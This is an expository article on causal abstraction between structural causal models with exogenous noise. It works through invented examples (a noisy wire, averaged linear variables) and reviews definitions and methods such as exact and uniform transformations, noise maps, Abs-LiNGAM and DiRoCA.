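# Causal abstraction between stochastic causal models with exogenous noise

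## Random causal models, and what it means for one to summarise another

Causal abstraction is the study of when a coarse causal model faithfully summarises a more detailed one. A researcher can describe a person in terms of firing neurons or beliefs and desires, and an election in terms of individual voters or blocs such as midwestern blue-collar workers. Beckers and Halpern (2018) open *Abstracting Causal Models* with both examples and ask what it should mean for the coarse description to be faithful. The usual answer is that changing something in the detailed model and making the corresponding change in the coarse one should give matching results.

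Randomness complicates that answer. Most causal models omit some causes, and these make the variables differ from run to run even when nobody intervenes. Two random models can match in more than one sense, so a definition of faithful summary has to specify which one it means.

### A causal model with noise in it

The standard formal object is the structural causal model (SCM), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines an SCM by four parts: endogenous variables, whose values the model determines; exogenous variables, or exogenous noise, whose values come from outside the model; a function for each endogenous variable that computes its value from its direct causes and its noise; and a probability distribution over the noise. One full setting of the noise is a context, or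 noise state.

A noisy wire makes a small example (the numbers are invented). A sender puts a bit X on the wire and a bit Y arrives at the far end. The noise variable U_X is a fair coin, and U_Y equals 1 with probability 0.1, independently of U_X. The functions are:

X = U_X

Y = X if U_Y = 0, and Y = 1 − X if U_Y = 1

So the wire copies the bit unless U_Y flips it. Within any one noise state nothing random remains, because both functions are deterministic.

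An intervention sets a variable to a fixed value. For example, do(X=1) replaces the function for X with the constant 1 and leaves the function for Y and the noise distribution unchanged. With two binary noise variables there are only four noise states, so the whole model fits in a table.

| U_X | U_Y | Probability | X | Y | Y after do(X=1) | Y after do(X=0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
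| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of an outcome is the total probability of the noise states that lead to it. After do(X=1), Y is 1 in the two rows where U_Y = 0. Each of these rows has probability 0.45, so under the interventional distribution, Y is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1.

The adding-up has a name. The pushforward of a distribution through a function is the distribution obtained by applying the function to every outcome and collecting the probability wherever it lands. In a model without causal loops one can compose all the functions into a single deterministic map from noise to endogenous variables, which *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) calls the mixing function. Pushing the noise distribution through this map gives the observational distribution, the one that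 holds when nobody interferes. An intervention alters the map, and pushing the same noise through the altered map gives the interventional distribution. In symbols close to those of Beckers and Halpern, with M(u, do(X=x)) for the outcome in noise state u after the intervention:

P(v after do(X=x)) = P({u : M(u, do(X=x)) = v})

### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues match to seeing, doing and imagining. At the first level, one observes a variable and updates one's beliefs about others. If Y, the bit that arrives on the wire, is observed to be 1, then X, the bit the sender put in, is 90 per cent likely to be 1. At the second level, one intervenes on a variable. Forcing Y to be 1 does not affect the sender, so X is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

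Observational and interventional probabilities can support opposite conclusions. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a hospital where a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps those patients and harms everyone else, and doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients show. Because the drug goes mostly to the patients it helps, it looks beneficial, with 74 per cent of those who take it surviving, against 32 per cent of those who don't. But if everyone were forced to take the drug, 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if no one took it.

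Questions at the third level are counterfactual, meaning they are about what would have happened in the same run, with the same noise, if something had been different. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that typically interventional questions are about the future and counterfactual questions are about an event that has already occurred.

Suppose the sender put in a 1 and a 0 came out. Only the last row of the table fits, so U_Y must have been 1. If we keep that noise state and set X to 0, the output is 1, so a 1 would certainly have arrived had the sender sent 0 in that run. The interventional distribution for do(X=0) gives a 1 only 10 per cent of the time, because it averages over all four rows. By the same counterfactual procedure, only about 2 per cent of the untreated patients who died in the imaginary hospital would have lived with the drug.

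In general, the evidence from a run rules out some noise states but leaves more than one, so the answer to a counterfactual question is a probability over the states that remain. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) also writes counterfactual distributions as pushforwards of the noise distribution, but the map now sends each noise state to its outcomes in several altered models at once. The first two levels, observation and intervention, don't require this joint map, because their distributions can be computed by averaging over the noise without tracking which state produced which outcome.

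The levels are nested because, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) points out, counterfactuals determine the interventional distributions, and observing is the empty intervention. But Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every SCM, in a measure-theoretic sense, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the next level up unanswered. One exception is a model in which X is a coin toss and Y always equals X. Its first two levels determine the third because no noise enters between X and Y.

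### The same wire with the noise out of sight

There is a second way to write a random causal model. A Markov kernel is a rule that gives a probability distribution over outputs for each input; when everything is finite it is a stochastic matrix, a table whose rows each sum to 1. The kernel for Y on the wire is:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| X = 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, a review of the competing definitions, Zennaro (2022) notes that it is convenient to write an SCM as a collection of such matrices, one for each endogenous variable. This notation omits U_Y, and the second row of Y's matrix gives the effect of do(X=1). As long as the noise terms of different variables are independent, the matrices contain all the information needed to compute observational and interventional distributions.

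Kernels do not determine the counterfactuals, which is easiest to see by putting noise back in. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, recalls a standard recipe: draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and feed it into the quantile function of the desired conditional distribution. For the wire, this gives two thresholds. If X = 1, Y is 1 whenever u exceeds 0.1; if X = 0, Y is 1 whenever u exceeds 0.9. The kernel is the same as before. Consider again the run where a 1 went in and a 0 came out. Here u must have been at most 0.1, so a 0 would have come out whatever the sender did. In the flipping version, sending a 0 in that run would certainly have produced a 1. Sending bits and counting what arrives cannot distinguish the two versions, however many bits are sent.

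De Lara's example is a fictitious drug trial with doses from 0 to 10. Health after dose t follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean 10 sin(πt/14). One SCM adds a noise term to the mean at every dose. Another adds it below dose 5 and subtracts it above. The noise is symmetric around zero, so both models give the same distribution at each dose. Alice took dose 4 and scored 5, which is about 2.8 below average. Had she taken dose 6, her score would have been about 6.9 under the first model and about 12.6 under the second, although the population average rises by about 1.9 between the two doses in both models.

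Some people see this as a reason to avoid the third level. De Lara reports that the statistician Philip Dawid called such statements "metaphysical" and advised limiting causal analysis to interventions. De Lara agrees that they rest on a choice that data cannot check, but defends them because concepts such as harm, credit and individual fairness depend on them. The disagreement matters less for a computer simulation than for Alice, because whoever runs the simulation can store its random numbers and replay them.

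### Two routes to the same place

To define when one SCM summarises another, we need two models, so we add some physical detail to the wire. In the low-level model, the far end carries a voltage V with four levels, 0 to 3. The bit travels and may flip as before, but a received 0 now appears as voltage 0 or 1, and a received 1 as voltage 2 or 3, with a fair coin U_V choosing within each pair. The high-level model is the original wire, with only X and Y, and three maps connect the two models.

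- The state map τ takes low-level endogenous states to high-level ones. It keeps X, and it turns V into Y = 1 if the voltage is 2 or more and Y = 0 otherwise.
- The intervention map ω takes each allowed low-level intervention to a high-level one. It sends do(X=1) to do(X=1), and both do(V=2) and do(V=3) to do(Y=1).
- The noise map τ_U, which some papers write γ, takes low-level noise states to high-level ones. It keeps U_X and U_Y and drops U_V.

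Beckers and Halpern explain the consistency requirement as two routes from a low-level intervention up to the high level, which must end in the same place. Start from do(X=1). On one route, intervene first and then summarise. The low-level model gives the voltages 0, 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities 0.05, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.45, and pushing these through τ gives Y = 1 a probability of 0.9. On the other route, summarise first: ω turns the intervention into the high-level do(X=1), whose effect is already in the table above, and it is 0.9 again. Writing P_L and P_H for the low-level and high-level distributions, the requirement is that for every allowed low-level intervention i,

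τ(P_L after i) = P_H after ω(i)

Two models that satisfy this equation form an exact transformation, a notion that Rubenstein and colleagues introduced in 2017. Zennaro reviews definitions that use measure theory and others that use category theory, and finds the two-route idea in all of them. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) still uses this formulation.

Each low-level model comes with a list of allowed interventions, and the high-level model has to account for only those, so a shorter list makes the test easier to pass. In another example of Beckers and Halpern, 99 voters respond to two campaign advertisements, and the high-level model records only the vote totals of three groups of 33 and which side won. Running or pulling an advertisement makes sense at both levels, but forcing voter number 3 to vote yes has no clear high-level counterpart.

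Real models seldom pass this test exactly. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024) defines an abstraction error as the distance between the distributions that the two routes produce, taking the largest value over the choices of variables to intervene on and to observe. The definition requires choosing a distance. A common choice is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a summary of the wire gave Y = 1 a probability of 0.85 after do(X=1) instead of 0.9, the distance would be 0.05.

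### In distribution, or run by run

The two-route equation compares distributions, so the noise has been averaged out before the comparison starts, and τ_U plays no part in it. A stricter requirement brings it in. For every low-level noise state u and every allowed intervention i,

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

where M_L and M_H give the outcome of a single run. Beckers and Halpern build this condition into a stricter relation that they call τ-abstraction. If it holds, agreement in distribution follows, provided that the high-level noise has the distribution that τ_U pushes up from below.

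The voltage model passes. In the run with U_X = 0, U_Y = 1 and U_V = 1, if we force X to be 1, the bit flips to 0 and the voltage is 1, which τ maps to Y = 0. Dropping U_V and running the high-level wire with U_Y = 1 also gives Y = 0, and the results also match for the other noise states.

Suppose we replace the high-level wire with its threshold version. The interventional distributions don't change, so the two routes still agree. But in some runs of the low-level model, sending a 1 would deliver a 0 and sending a 0 would deliver a 1. The threshold wire always delivers 0 when u is at most 0.1, always delivers 1 when u is above 0.9, and copies the bit in between. No value of u flips both bits, so no noise map can exist.

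Current practice mostly avoids the problem. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) include a noise map in their consistency condition, which they state run by run. But they test it on ten simulated systems whose high-level models are all deterministic, so the noise map has no effect. Where the low-level simulator draws its own random numbers, as in their simulation of a gas, they compare distributions. They leave nontrivial noise maps to future work. When both models are random, the definition of a faithful summary must specify whether they have to agree in distribution or run by run, a choice that deterministic models don't require.

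## Averages in a linear model with noise: matching interventional distributions

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, required the models to agree only in distribution. Many of their examples involve measurement. A thermometer measures the temperature of a gas without measuring its individual molecules, and a neuroscientist may work with the average activity of a brain region instead of single neurons. They wanted to know when such aggregates can count as causes. Averages in a linear model are the easiest case to work through by hand, and a small change to the coefficients can stop the models' interventional distributions from matching.

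### What an exact transformation requires

An exact transformation has to satisfy the two-route equation for every allowed low-level intervention. Rubenstein and colleagues add two conditions on the intervention map ω. One is that ω must be surjective, meaning every high-level intervention corresponds to at least one low-level intervention. So if people can carry out the low-level interventions, they can carry out the high-level ones too.

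ω must also preserve order. One intervention comes before another if the other sets the same variables to the same values and possibly sets more. For example, do(X1=0) comes before do(X1=0, X2=0), because an experimenter can fix X1 and then fix X2 without undoing anything. If i comes before j at the low level, ω(i) must come before ω(j) at the high level, or equal it.

Even when all the distributions match, the map ω from low-level to high-level interventions can send "no intervention" to an intervention, or turn adding an intervention into undoing one. Rubenstein and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, X2 always equals −X1 in the low-level model, and the high-level model records only the sum X1 + X2. Without intervention the sum is always 0, as it would be under do(sum=0), so the distributions match even though ω sends "no intervention" to do(sum=0). In the second, X1 is always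 1 unless someone intervenes on it, and the distributions match when ω sends do(X2=0) to do(sum=1) and do(X1=0, X2=0) to do(sum=0). An experimenter who has set X2 to 0 can then set X1 to 0 as well, but in the high-level model this step would mean undoing do(sum=1).

The allowed interventions can reflect what people can physically do. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a room with a window and two light bulbs, where someone who can't reach the switch can still take the bulbs out. Their model allows removing either bulb or both, but not forcing a bulb to be on or making the room dark in the daytime.

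They prove that three kinds of simplification are exact, and note that longer lists of interventions would break them:

- A modeller can drop variables that affect nothing else and, in a model without causal loops, variables that nobody intervenes on, whose randomness then joins the noise of the variables they affect.
- A modeller can replace groups of variables with their averages if the coefficients satisfy a condition on their sums.
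- A modeller can replace a linear process that settles down over time with a model of its equilibrium, which may contain causal loops, provided that the noise stays constant throughout each run.

### The average of two variables

Suppose that X1 and X2 affect Y1 and Y2 as follows (the numbers are invented):

X1 = U1

X2 = U2

Y1 = X1 + 0.5·X2 + V1

Y2 = X1 + 1.5·X2 + V2

U1, U2, V1 and V2 are noise. The high-level model keeps only the mean of the Xs and the mean of the Ys. Adding the last two equations gives 2·X1 + 2·X2 + V1 + V2, and halving the result gives

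mean Y = 2·(mean X) + mean V

The total of the Ys depends on X1 and X2 only through their sum, because a one-unit increase in X1 adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the total and a one-unit increase in X2 adds 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.

The general theorem covers n variables X_j and m variables Y_i. Write A_ij for the coefficient of X_j in the equation for Y_i. If every column of A sums to the same number a, then

mean Y = (1/m)·Σ_j (Σ_i A_ij)·X_j + mean V = (an/m)·(mean X) + mean V

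Rubenstein and colleagues print the coefficient as a/m, which seems to be a slip, because it would give 1 instead of 2 in the example above. Beckers and Halpern write an/m when they restate the result.

The allowed interventions are to do nothing, set all the Xs, set all the Ys, or set everything. ω averages the values, so do(X=(3,1)) and do(X=(1,3)) both become do(mean X=2). The high-level model has only one distribution of mean Y under do(mean X=2), so the two low-level interventions must have the same effect on mean Y. The table shows the expected values for the model above and for an altered model where both equations use the coefficients 1 and 0.5.

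| Model | Intervention | Y1 | Y2 | Mean Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns sum to 2 and 2 | do(X=(3,1)) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Columns sum to 2 and 2 | do(X=(1,3)) | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Columns sum to 2 and 1 | do(X=(3,1)) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Columns sum to 2 and 1 | do(X=(1,3)) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The two interventions affect Y1 and Y2 differently. These differences cancel in the mean in the original model but not in the altered one, and no high-level equation can fix this. If V1 and V2 are independent standard normal variables, mean Y in the altered model is normal with variance 0.5 and a mean of either 3.5 or 2.5, depending on the intervention. The total variation distance between these two distributions is about 0.52, so any single distribution for do(mean X=2) is at least 0.26 from one of them. Total cholesterol fails similarly because it adds two kinds of cholesterol with opposite effects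 on heart disease.

Whether the averages form a valid abstraction depends on which interventions are allowed. If interventions could only set X1 and X2 to the same value, mean Y in the altered model would equal 1.5·(mean X) + mean V after every intervention. The distributions would still fail to match when there is no intervention, because X1 and X2 then differ and their difference adds to the spread of mean Y. Allowing more interventions can make the abstraction fail even for the original model. After do(X1=3), for example, mean X would be 1.5 + X2/2. In the high-level model, mean X would be constant under an intervention on it and would vary around 0 without one, so do(X1=3) has no high-level counterpart.

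The derivation also shows that the high-level noise is the average of U1 and U2 for mean X, and the average of V1 and V2 for mean Y. If all four are independent standard normal variables, each average has variance (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. After do(X=(3,1)), mean Y is normal with mean 4 and variance 0.5. Without an intervention, the variance of mean Y is 4·0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5, because mean X also varies.

The average of n independent noise terms, each with variance 1, has variance 1/n, so summaries of large groups can look almost deterministic. But the theorem doesn't require the noise terms to be independent. If V1 and V2 were always equal, their average would still have variance 1, and if V2 were always −V1, the high-level equation for mean Y would have no noise.

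Individual runs also match in this example, so averaging the noise terms is a noise map. For example, if V1 = 1 and V2 = −0.4, then do(X=(3,1)) gives Y1 = 4.5 and Y2 = 4.1, with a mean of 4.3. The high-level equation gives the same value, 2·2 + 0.3 = 4.3.

### Unequal weights and links within a group

*Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu, 2024) allows τ to be any linear map, so a summary can weight its variables unequally or leave some out. Variables in the same group can also affect each other. However, the paper has a stricter requirement, that the models agree run by run, as in τ-abstraction, for every possible high-level intervention. It assumes that the models have no causal loops, the noise terms are independent, and no causal paths cancel each other out.

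Massidda and colleagues call the low-level variables that have a non-zero weight in a high-level variable its relevant variables. Forcing the high-level variable to a value requires forcing all of them, because any left free would keep it varying. They prove that two high-level variables cannot share a relevant variable. If they did, setting one would also affect the other in cases where it should not.

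In this setting the noise map is unique. Anyone who knows all the endogenous values in a linear model without loops can work backwards to the noise. So one can run the low-level model, apply τ, and calculate which high-level noise would have produced the result. In matrix form the noise map takes a noise state e to Sᵀe, with

S = F·T·G⁻¹

where T contains the weights of τ, and F and G describe how noise turns into endogenous values in the low-level and high-level models.

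The noise weights can differ from the weights in τ. In one of the paper's examples, the high-level variable is the sum of X1 and X2, and X1 affects X2 with a coefficient of 1. Then X1 = E1 and X2 = E1 + E2, so the sum is 2·E1 + E2. E1 counts twice because it enters the sum directly and again through X2. With standard normal noise, the high-level noise has variance 5, whereas E1 + E2 would have variance 2.

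A variable that τ ignores can still contribute noise if it affects a relevant variable. Massidda and colleagues define the block of a high-level variable as all the low-level variables whose noise reaches that variable. If two blocks overlap, the corresponding high-level noise terms share some low-level noise, so they are no longer independent.

Their main theorem turns abstraction into a condition on coefficients. The blocks must follow the causal order of the high-level model, and for each pair of high-level variables i and j,

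W_ij·s_j = m_ij·t_i

Here t_i contains the weights that τ gives to the variables in block i, s_j contains the noise weights for block j, W_ij contains the low-level coefficients from block i to block j, and m_ij is the high-level coefficient. Each entry on the left is how much the summary of block j rises when one variable in block i rises by one unit and the other blocks are held fixed. These amounts must be proportional to the variables' weights in t_i.

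In the original averaging example, X1 and X2 each raise mean Y by 1 per unit, and each has a weight of 0.5 in mean X. The ratio of effect to weight is 2 for both, which is the high-level coefficient. In the altered model, X1 still raises mean Y by 1 but X2 raises it by only 0.5, so equal weights fail. Weights of 2/3 for X1 and 1/3 for X2 work, because both ratios are then 1.5. With these weights, the summary is 7/3 under do(X=(3,1)) and 5/3 under do(X=(1,3)), and multiplying by 1.5 gives the correct values of mean Y, 3.5 and 2.5. A single number can therefore still summarise X1 and X2, as long as X1 gets twice the weight of X2. Finding suitable weights is harder when the group affects several high-level variables, because the same weights have to work for all of them.

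Some groupings fail regardless of the coefficients. Suppose X1 affects X2, X2 affects X3, and a modeller groups X1 with X2, giving both a non-zero weight. Changing X1 while holding X2 fixed changes the group's summary but not X3. Changing X2 can alter the summary by the same amount and also change X3, so the high-level model would have to predict two different effects on X3 from the same change in the summary.

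### Learning the summary from data

The block condition can be used to check two models that are already known. Massidda and colleagues also propose Abs-LiNGAM, which learns both models and the map between them from observational data. It builds on an earlier method, LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model), and requires noise that is not normally distributed.

A two-variable example shows why. Let X = E1 and Y = X + E2, with E1 and E2 independent and drawn from the same distribution. The best linear prediction of X from Y has slope 1/2 and error (E1 − E2)/2. If the noise is normal, this error is independent of Y, so the false model in which Y causes X fits the data exactly as well as the true one. Exponential noise is never negative, so the absolute value of the error is at most Y/2. The error therefore depends on Y, which rules out the false model because LiNGAM requires the noise to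 be independent of the cause.

Abs-LiNGAM assumes that low-level data are plentiful and that a few paired samples record both levels at once. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the weights of τ from the paired samples by least squares, treating very small weights as zero.
2. Apply the estimated τ to the large low-level dataset, which produces a large high-level dataset.
3. Run DirectLiNGAM, a version of LiNGAM, on the high-level data to find the high-level causal graph.
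4. Run DirectLiNGAM on the low-level data, ruling out any causal path between two groups if the high-level graph has no path between them.

The last step is where the method saves time, because finding the causal graph of a large model is slow.

Massidda and colleagues tested the method on simulated models with exponential noise. They generated random high-level graphs with five variables and eight links, and for each sampled a low-level model that satisfies the block condition. One experiment varied the number of paired samples, using low-level models with 25 to 50 variables. Another varied the size of the low-level model, using twice as many paired samples as low-level variables. Over 30 runs, they measured the method's running time and how well it recovered the low-level graph, using the area under the ROC curve (a standard score for separating true links from false ones). They compared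 the method with running DirectLiNGAM directly on the low-level data.

With too few paired samples, Abs-LiNGAM ruled out paths that existed and did worse than the direct method. Once the number of pairs approached the number of low-level variables, it recovered the graph about as well as the direct method and took much less time. This threshold makes sense because least squares estimates one weight per low-level variable for each summary, and with fewer pairs than weights, the weights are not uniquely determined. Repeating the high-level search on random subsets of the data improved the results with little extra computation.

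The simulated models satisfied the method's assumptions by construction, so these tests show that it works when those assumptions hold. Larger groups could also be a problem because LiNGAM relies on noise that is not normally distributed. A high-level noise term is a weighted sum of low-level ones, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a normal distribution, so the high-level noise should become closer to normal as groups grow.

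### When the noise distribution is wrong

An exact transformation holds for a particular pair of noise distributions, one at each level. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* addresses the case where the data misrepresent these distributions or the distributions later change. Such errors and changes matter little if the block condition holds, because the noise map takes any change in the low-level noise to the corresponding change in the high-level noise. They matter when no exact linear summary exists, because the best approximation depends on which low-level states are common, which in turn depends on the noise.

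The paper first gives an exact definition, which takes a set of low-level noise distributions and a set of high-level ones and requires the two routes to agree for every pairing. This is almost impossible to satisfy. If V1 and V2 in the averaging example became more variable, the noise in mean Y would have to become more variable too, but the definition also pairs the new low-level noise with the old high-level noise. The useful version is the approximate one, which requires only that the worst mismatch be small.

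The paper uses the 2-Wasserstein distance to define which noise distributions are plausible. A coupling of two distributions is a way of drawing from both jointly, and each coupling has an average squared distance between the two draws. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of the smallest such average. For instance, shifting a standard normal distribution by 0.5 moves it a distance of 0.5. The ambiguity set contains all noise distributions within a chosen radius of the estimated one, with a separate radius for each level.

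The learning method, DiRoCA, first recovers noise samples by subtracting the value that each variable's equation predicts from the value in the data. It then looks for the matrix T that solves

min over T, max over Θ_L and Θ_H, of the average over interventions of ‖T·(X_L + Θ_L) − (X_H + Θ_H)‖²

The columns of X_L and X_H are low-level and high-level samples after matching interventions. The squared double bars denote the sum of squared entries. Θ_L and Θ_H are shifts in the noise, and the radii limit their total size. The algorithm alternates between changing the shifts to increase the mismatch and changing T to reduce it.

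The formula compares the two datasets sample by sample, even when they are independent of each other. This is not the same as comparing their distributions. The paper presents the sample-by-sample comparison as a computational shortcut and tests the learned maps on new samples.

A theorem in the paper bounds the worst-case error by the average over interventions of

(‖mismatch without shifts‖ + r_L·‖T‖ + r_H)²

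where r_L and r_H are the limits on the shifts and ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which T can stretch a vector. A matrix with large entries magnifies errors in the low-level noise, so preparing for the worst case favours smaller entries.

Another theorem gives a suggested radius, chosen so that the ambiguity set probably contains the true noise. For a model with d > 2 variables, this radius is proportional to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples. With six variables, halving the radius takes 64 times as many samples.

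The experiments cover simulated and real data, including measurements from battery manufacturing, coloured images of handwritten digits and a simulation of lung cancer diagnosis with six low-level and three high-level variables. The table gives average errors, so lower is better, but the numbers are comparable only within a column. For the first two columns, the researchers added random noise to every test sample. For the last two, they scrambled part of the intervention map or replaced the linear equations with non-linear ones.

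| Method | Batteries, added noise | Digits, added noise | Lung cancer, wrong intervention map | Lung cancer, wrong equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares as in Abs-LiNGAM (noisy variant) | 3330.9 | 470.7 | 359.5 | 381.3 |
| No protection (radius 0) | 320.2 | 22200.7 | 305.5 | 338.7 |
| DiRoCA, radius from the theorem | 297.2 | 215.0 | 459.1 | 500.1 |
| DiRoCA, best radius | 268.4 | 48.2 | 304.1 | 327.4 |

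The gains on the digit images are very large. On the batteries, the drop from 320.2 to 297.2 is small compared with standard deviations of about 150. The results in the last row are also better than a user should expect, because they use the best-performing radius in each setting, which a user would not know in advance.

On the lung cancer simulation, the theorem's radius of 0.11 at each level did much worse than no protection (a radius of 0), despite the paper's claim that DiRoCA consistently beats the alternatives under misspecification. The best radius was 4, and it is hard to see why 0.11 should do so much worse than both 0 and 4. The theorem's radius was too small here, but it was too large for the digits, where it was about 62 for the low-level noise and 20 worked better.

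In the linear simulations, the unprotected method was slightly more accurate than DiRoCA on clean or nearly clean data, but DiRoCA became more accurate as the contamination increased. In a non-linear version of the lung cancer simulation, DiRoCA was more accurate even on clean data, which the paper attributes to the unprotected method overfitting its training noise.

DiRoCA learns only linear maps, and it needs the causal graphs and the intervention map in advance. The digit images test the linear restriction because the true relation between pixels and high-level variables is not linear. When the researchers rotated the images by 30 degrees, the unprotected method had a relative error of about 1,781 per cent. DiRoCA's error was 102 per cent with the theorem's radius and 28 per cent with the best one. An error of 100 per cent is no better than guessing a constant, so DiRoCA was useful on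 this test only with a well-chosen radius.

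## Two unrelated models that pass the distribution test: why noise states must be mapped

An exact transformation requires the interventional distributions of two models to agree, but unrelated models can meet this requirement. Beckers and Halpern prove this by taking any two models, giving one noise state in each probability 1, and allowing only the empty intervention, which changes nothing. Each model then has only one possible outcome. If τ maps every state of one model to the other's only possible outcome, the distributions match.

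An invented example uses the noisy wire and a model of the weather. Suppose the sender always sends a 1 and the wire never flips it, so X and Y are both 1 in every run. In the weather model, R is 1 if it rains and S is 1 if the street is wet, with R = W and S = R, where W is noise. Suppose it never rains, so R and S are both 0. Let τ map all four states of the wire to (R, S) = (0, 0). Without intervention, the wire is in state (1, 1), which τ maps to (0, 0), and the weather model is also in state (0, 0). The weather model is therefore an exact transformation of the wire. A constant map in the other direction makes the wire an exact transformation of the weather model.

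This works because an exact transformation constrains the high-level model only in noise states that have positive probability, and only under the listed interventions. With one such noise state and one intervention, the test is a single comparison, which doesn't check whether rain wets the street or whether the wire copies its input.

### Requiring a match for every noise distribution

Beckers and Halpern's first fix is to stop relying on a single noise distribution. In a uniform transformation, τ and ω stay fixed, and for every low-level noise distribution there must be some high-level noise distribution that makes the high-level model an exact transformation of the low-level one. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* describes uniform transformations as requiring agreement for all pairs of noise distributions. This is stricter than Beckers and Halpern's definition, which requires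 only one suitable high-level distribution for each low-level one.

Suppose τ reverses both bits, so that (1, 1) becomes (0, 0) and (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). With the original noise distributions, the wire and weather models still match. But if the wire's noise changes so that the sender still sends a 1 and the wire always flips it, the outcome is (1, 0), which τ turns into a wet street without rain. The weather model cannot produce that state under any distribution of W, so it is not a uniform transformation of the wire model.

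Beckers and Halpern say that neither of their two unrelated models is a uniform transformation of the other, but this is wrong for the constant τ they use. A constant τ maps every distribution on the wire to one where (0, 0) has probability 1, and the weather model always gives that same distribution if W = 0 has probability 1. Ruling out the constant map takes a further requirement on τ, which they add later for a different reason.

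### From distributions to noise states

The definition of a uniform transformation mentions only distributions, but it turns out to be a condition on individual runs. Beckers and Halpern call a noise map τ_U compatible with τ if it satisfies the run-by-run equation, τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)), for every low-level noise state u and every allowed intervention i. They prove that a uniform transformation exists exactly when a compatible noise map does. The proof that a uniform transformation provides a noise map uses distributions that put all their probability on a single noise state:

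1. Pick a low-level noise state u and give it probability 1. The low-level outcome after each intervention i is now certain, and so is its summary τ(M_L(u, i)).
2. Because the transformation is uniform, some high-level noise distribution makes the same outcome certain after ω(i). For each intervention, the high-level noise states that give the right outcome therefore have a total probability of 1.
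3. If there are only countably many interventions, the noise states that fail for at least one of them have a total probability of 0. So at least one noise state gives the right outcome for every intervention. Let τ_U(u) be that state.

Conversely, a compatible noise map τ_U turns any low-level noise distribution into a high-level one. Under that high-level distribution, the probability of an outcome v after the intervention ω(i) is the total probability of the low-level noise states u for which M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) = v. By compatibility, these are the same noise states for which τ(M_L(u, i)) = v, so mapping the low-level model's outcomes through τ gives v the same probability.

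The theorem is false unless the set of interventions is countable, a condition its statement omits. Suppose Y is always 0 in the low-level model. In the high-level model, W is a noise variable distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and Y is 1 only if X exactly equals W. The allowed interventions are do(X=r) for every number r between 0 and 1. W equals any given r with probability 0, so Y is 0 with probability 1 after each intervention, and the two models' distributions always match. But any single value w of W gives Y = 1 after do(X=w), so no high-level noise state matches the low-level model under every intervention. This problem does not arise in finite models.

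The interventional distributions of the voltage model and the threshold wire agree when the flip probability is 0.1. But no noise map exists between the models, so by the theorem, some other noise distribution must separate them. To match a flip probability of q, the threshold wire has to put probability q on u ≤ 0.1, where it always delivers 0, and probability q on u > 0.9, where it always delivers 1. This is possible for any q up to 0.5, but above that the two probabilities would add up to more than 1. Testing only flip probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would therefore show a perfect match each time.

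*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* calls learning a uniform abstraction infeasible because it would require data from infinitely many noise distributions. Checking two finite models whose functions are known doesn't require such data. The voltage model has eight noise states, and for each one it is enough to find a high-level noise state that gives the right outcome after every allowed intervention.

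### One noise variable for each endogenous variable

Rubenstein and colleagues assume that each endogenous variable has its own noise variable, which affects nothing else directly. Beckers and Halpern show that a probabilistic model can be rewritten to satisfy this assumption, even if one exogenous variable, such as outside temperature, directly affects many endogenous variables. The rewritten model gives each endogenous variable its own copy of the entire noise state, and assigns positive probability only to settings where all the copies agree. Every statement about what happens after an intervention keeps its probability.

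Suppose A = U and B = U, where U is a fair coin. The new model has A = U_A and B = U_B, where U_A and U_B are copies of U that are both 0 with probability 1/2 and both 1 with probability 1/2. The copies are perfectly correlated, so having separate noise variables does not make the noise independent.

The probability distribution kept A and B equal by ruling out the settings where the copies disagree. A deterministic model has no distribution, so it allows U_A = 0 and U_B = 1. Then A is 0 and B is 1, which never happens in the original model.

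This affects uniform transformations because they must work for every noise distribution. The original model is trivially a uniform transformation of itself, but it is not a uniform transformation of the version with copies if τ leaves A and B unchanged. Two low-level models can therefore have identical interventional distributions and still differ in whether a given high-level model is a uniform transformation of them. Beckers and Halpern drop the assumption of separate noise variables, so a model's functions can include shared noise.

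### Letting the state map determine the interventions

A poorly chosen intervention map ω can still make different models appear equivalent. Beckers and Halpern compare a model where X1 = U1 and X2 = X1 with one where X1 = U1 and X2 = U2. X1 causes X2 only in the first model. The first model allows only the interventions do(X1=x), and the second allows only setting both variables to the same value, do(X1=x, X2=x). Each of these interventions produces the state (x, x). If τ leaves states unchanged and ω maps do(X1=x) to do(X1=x, X2=x), the outcomes therefore agree in every noise state. The same holds in reverse, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other.

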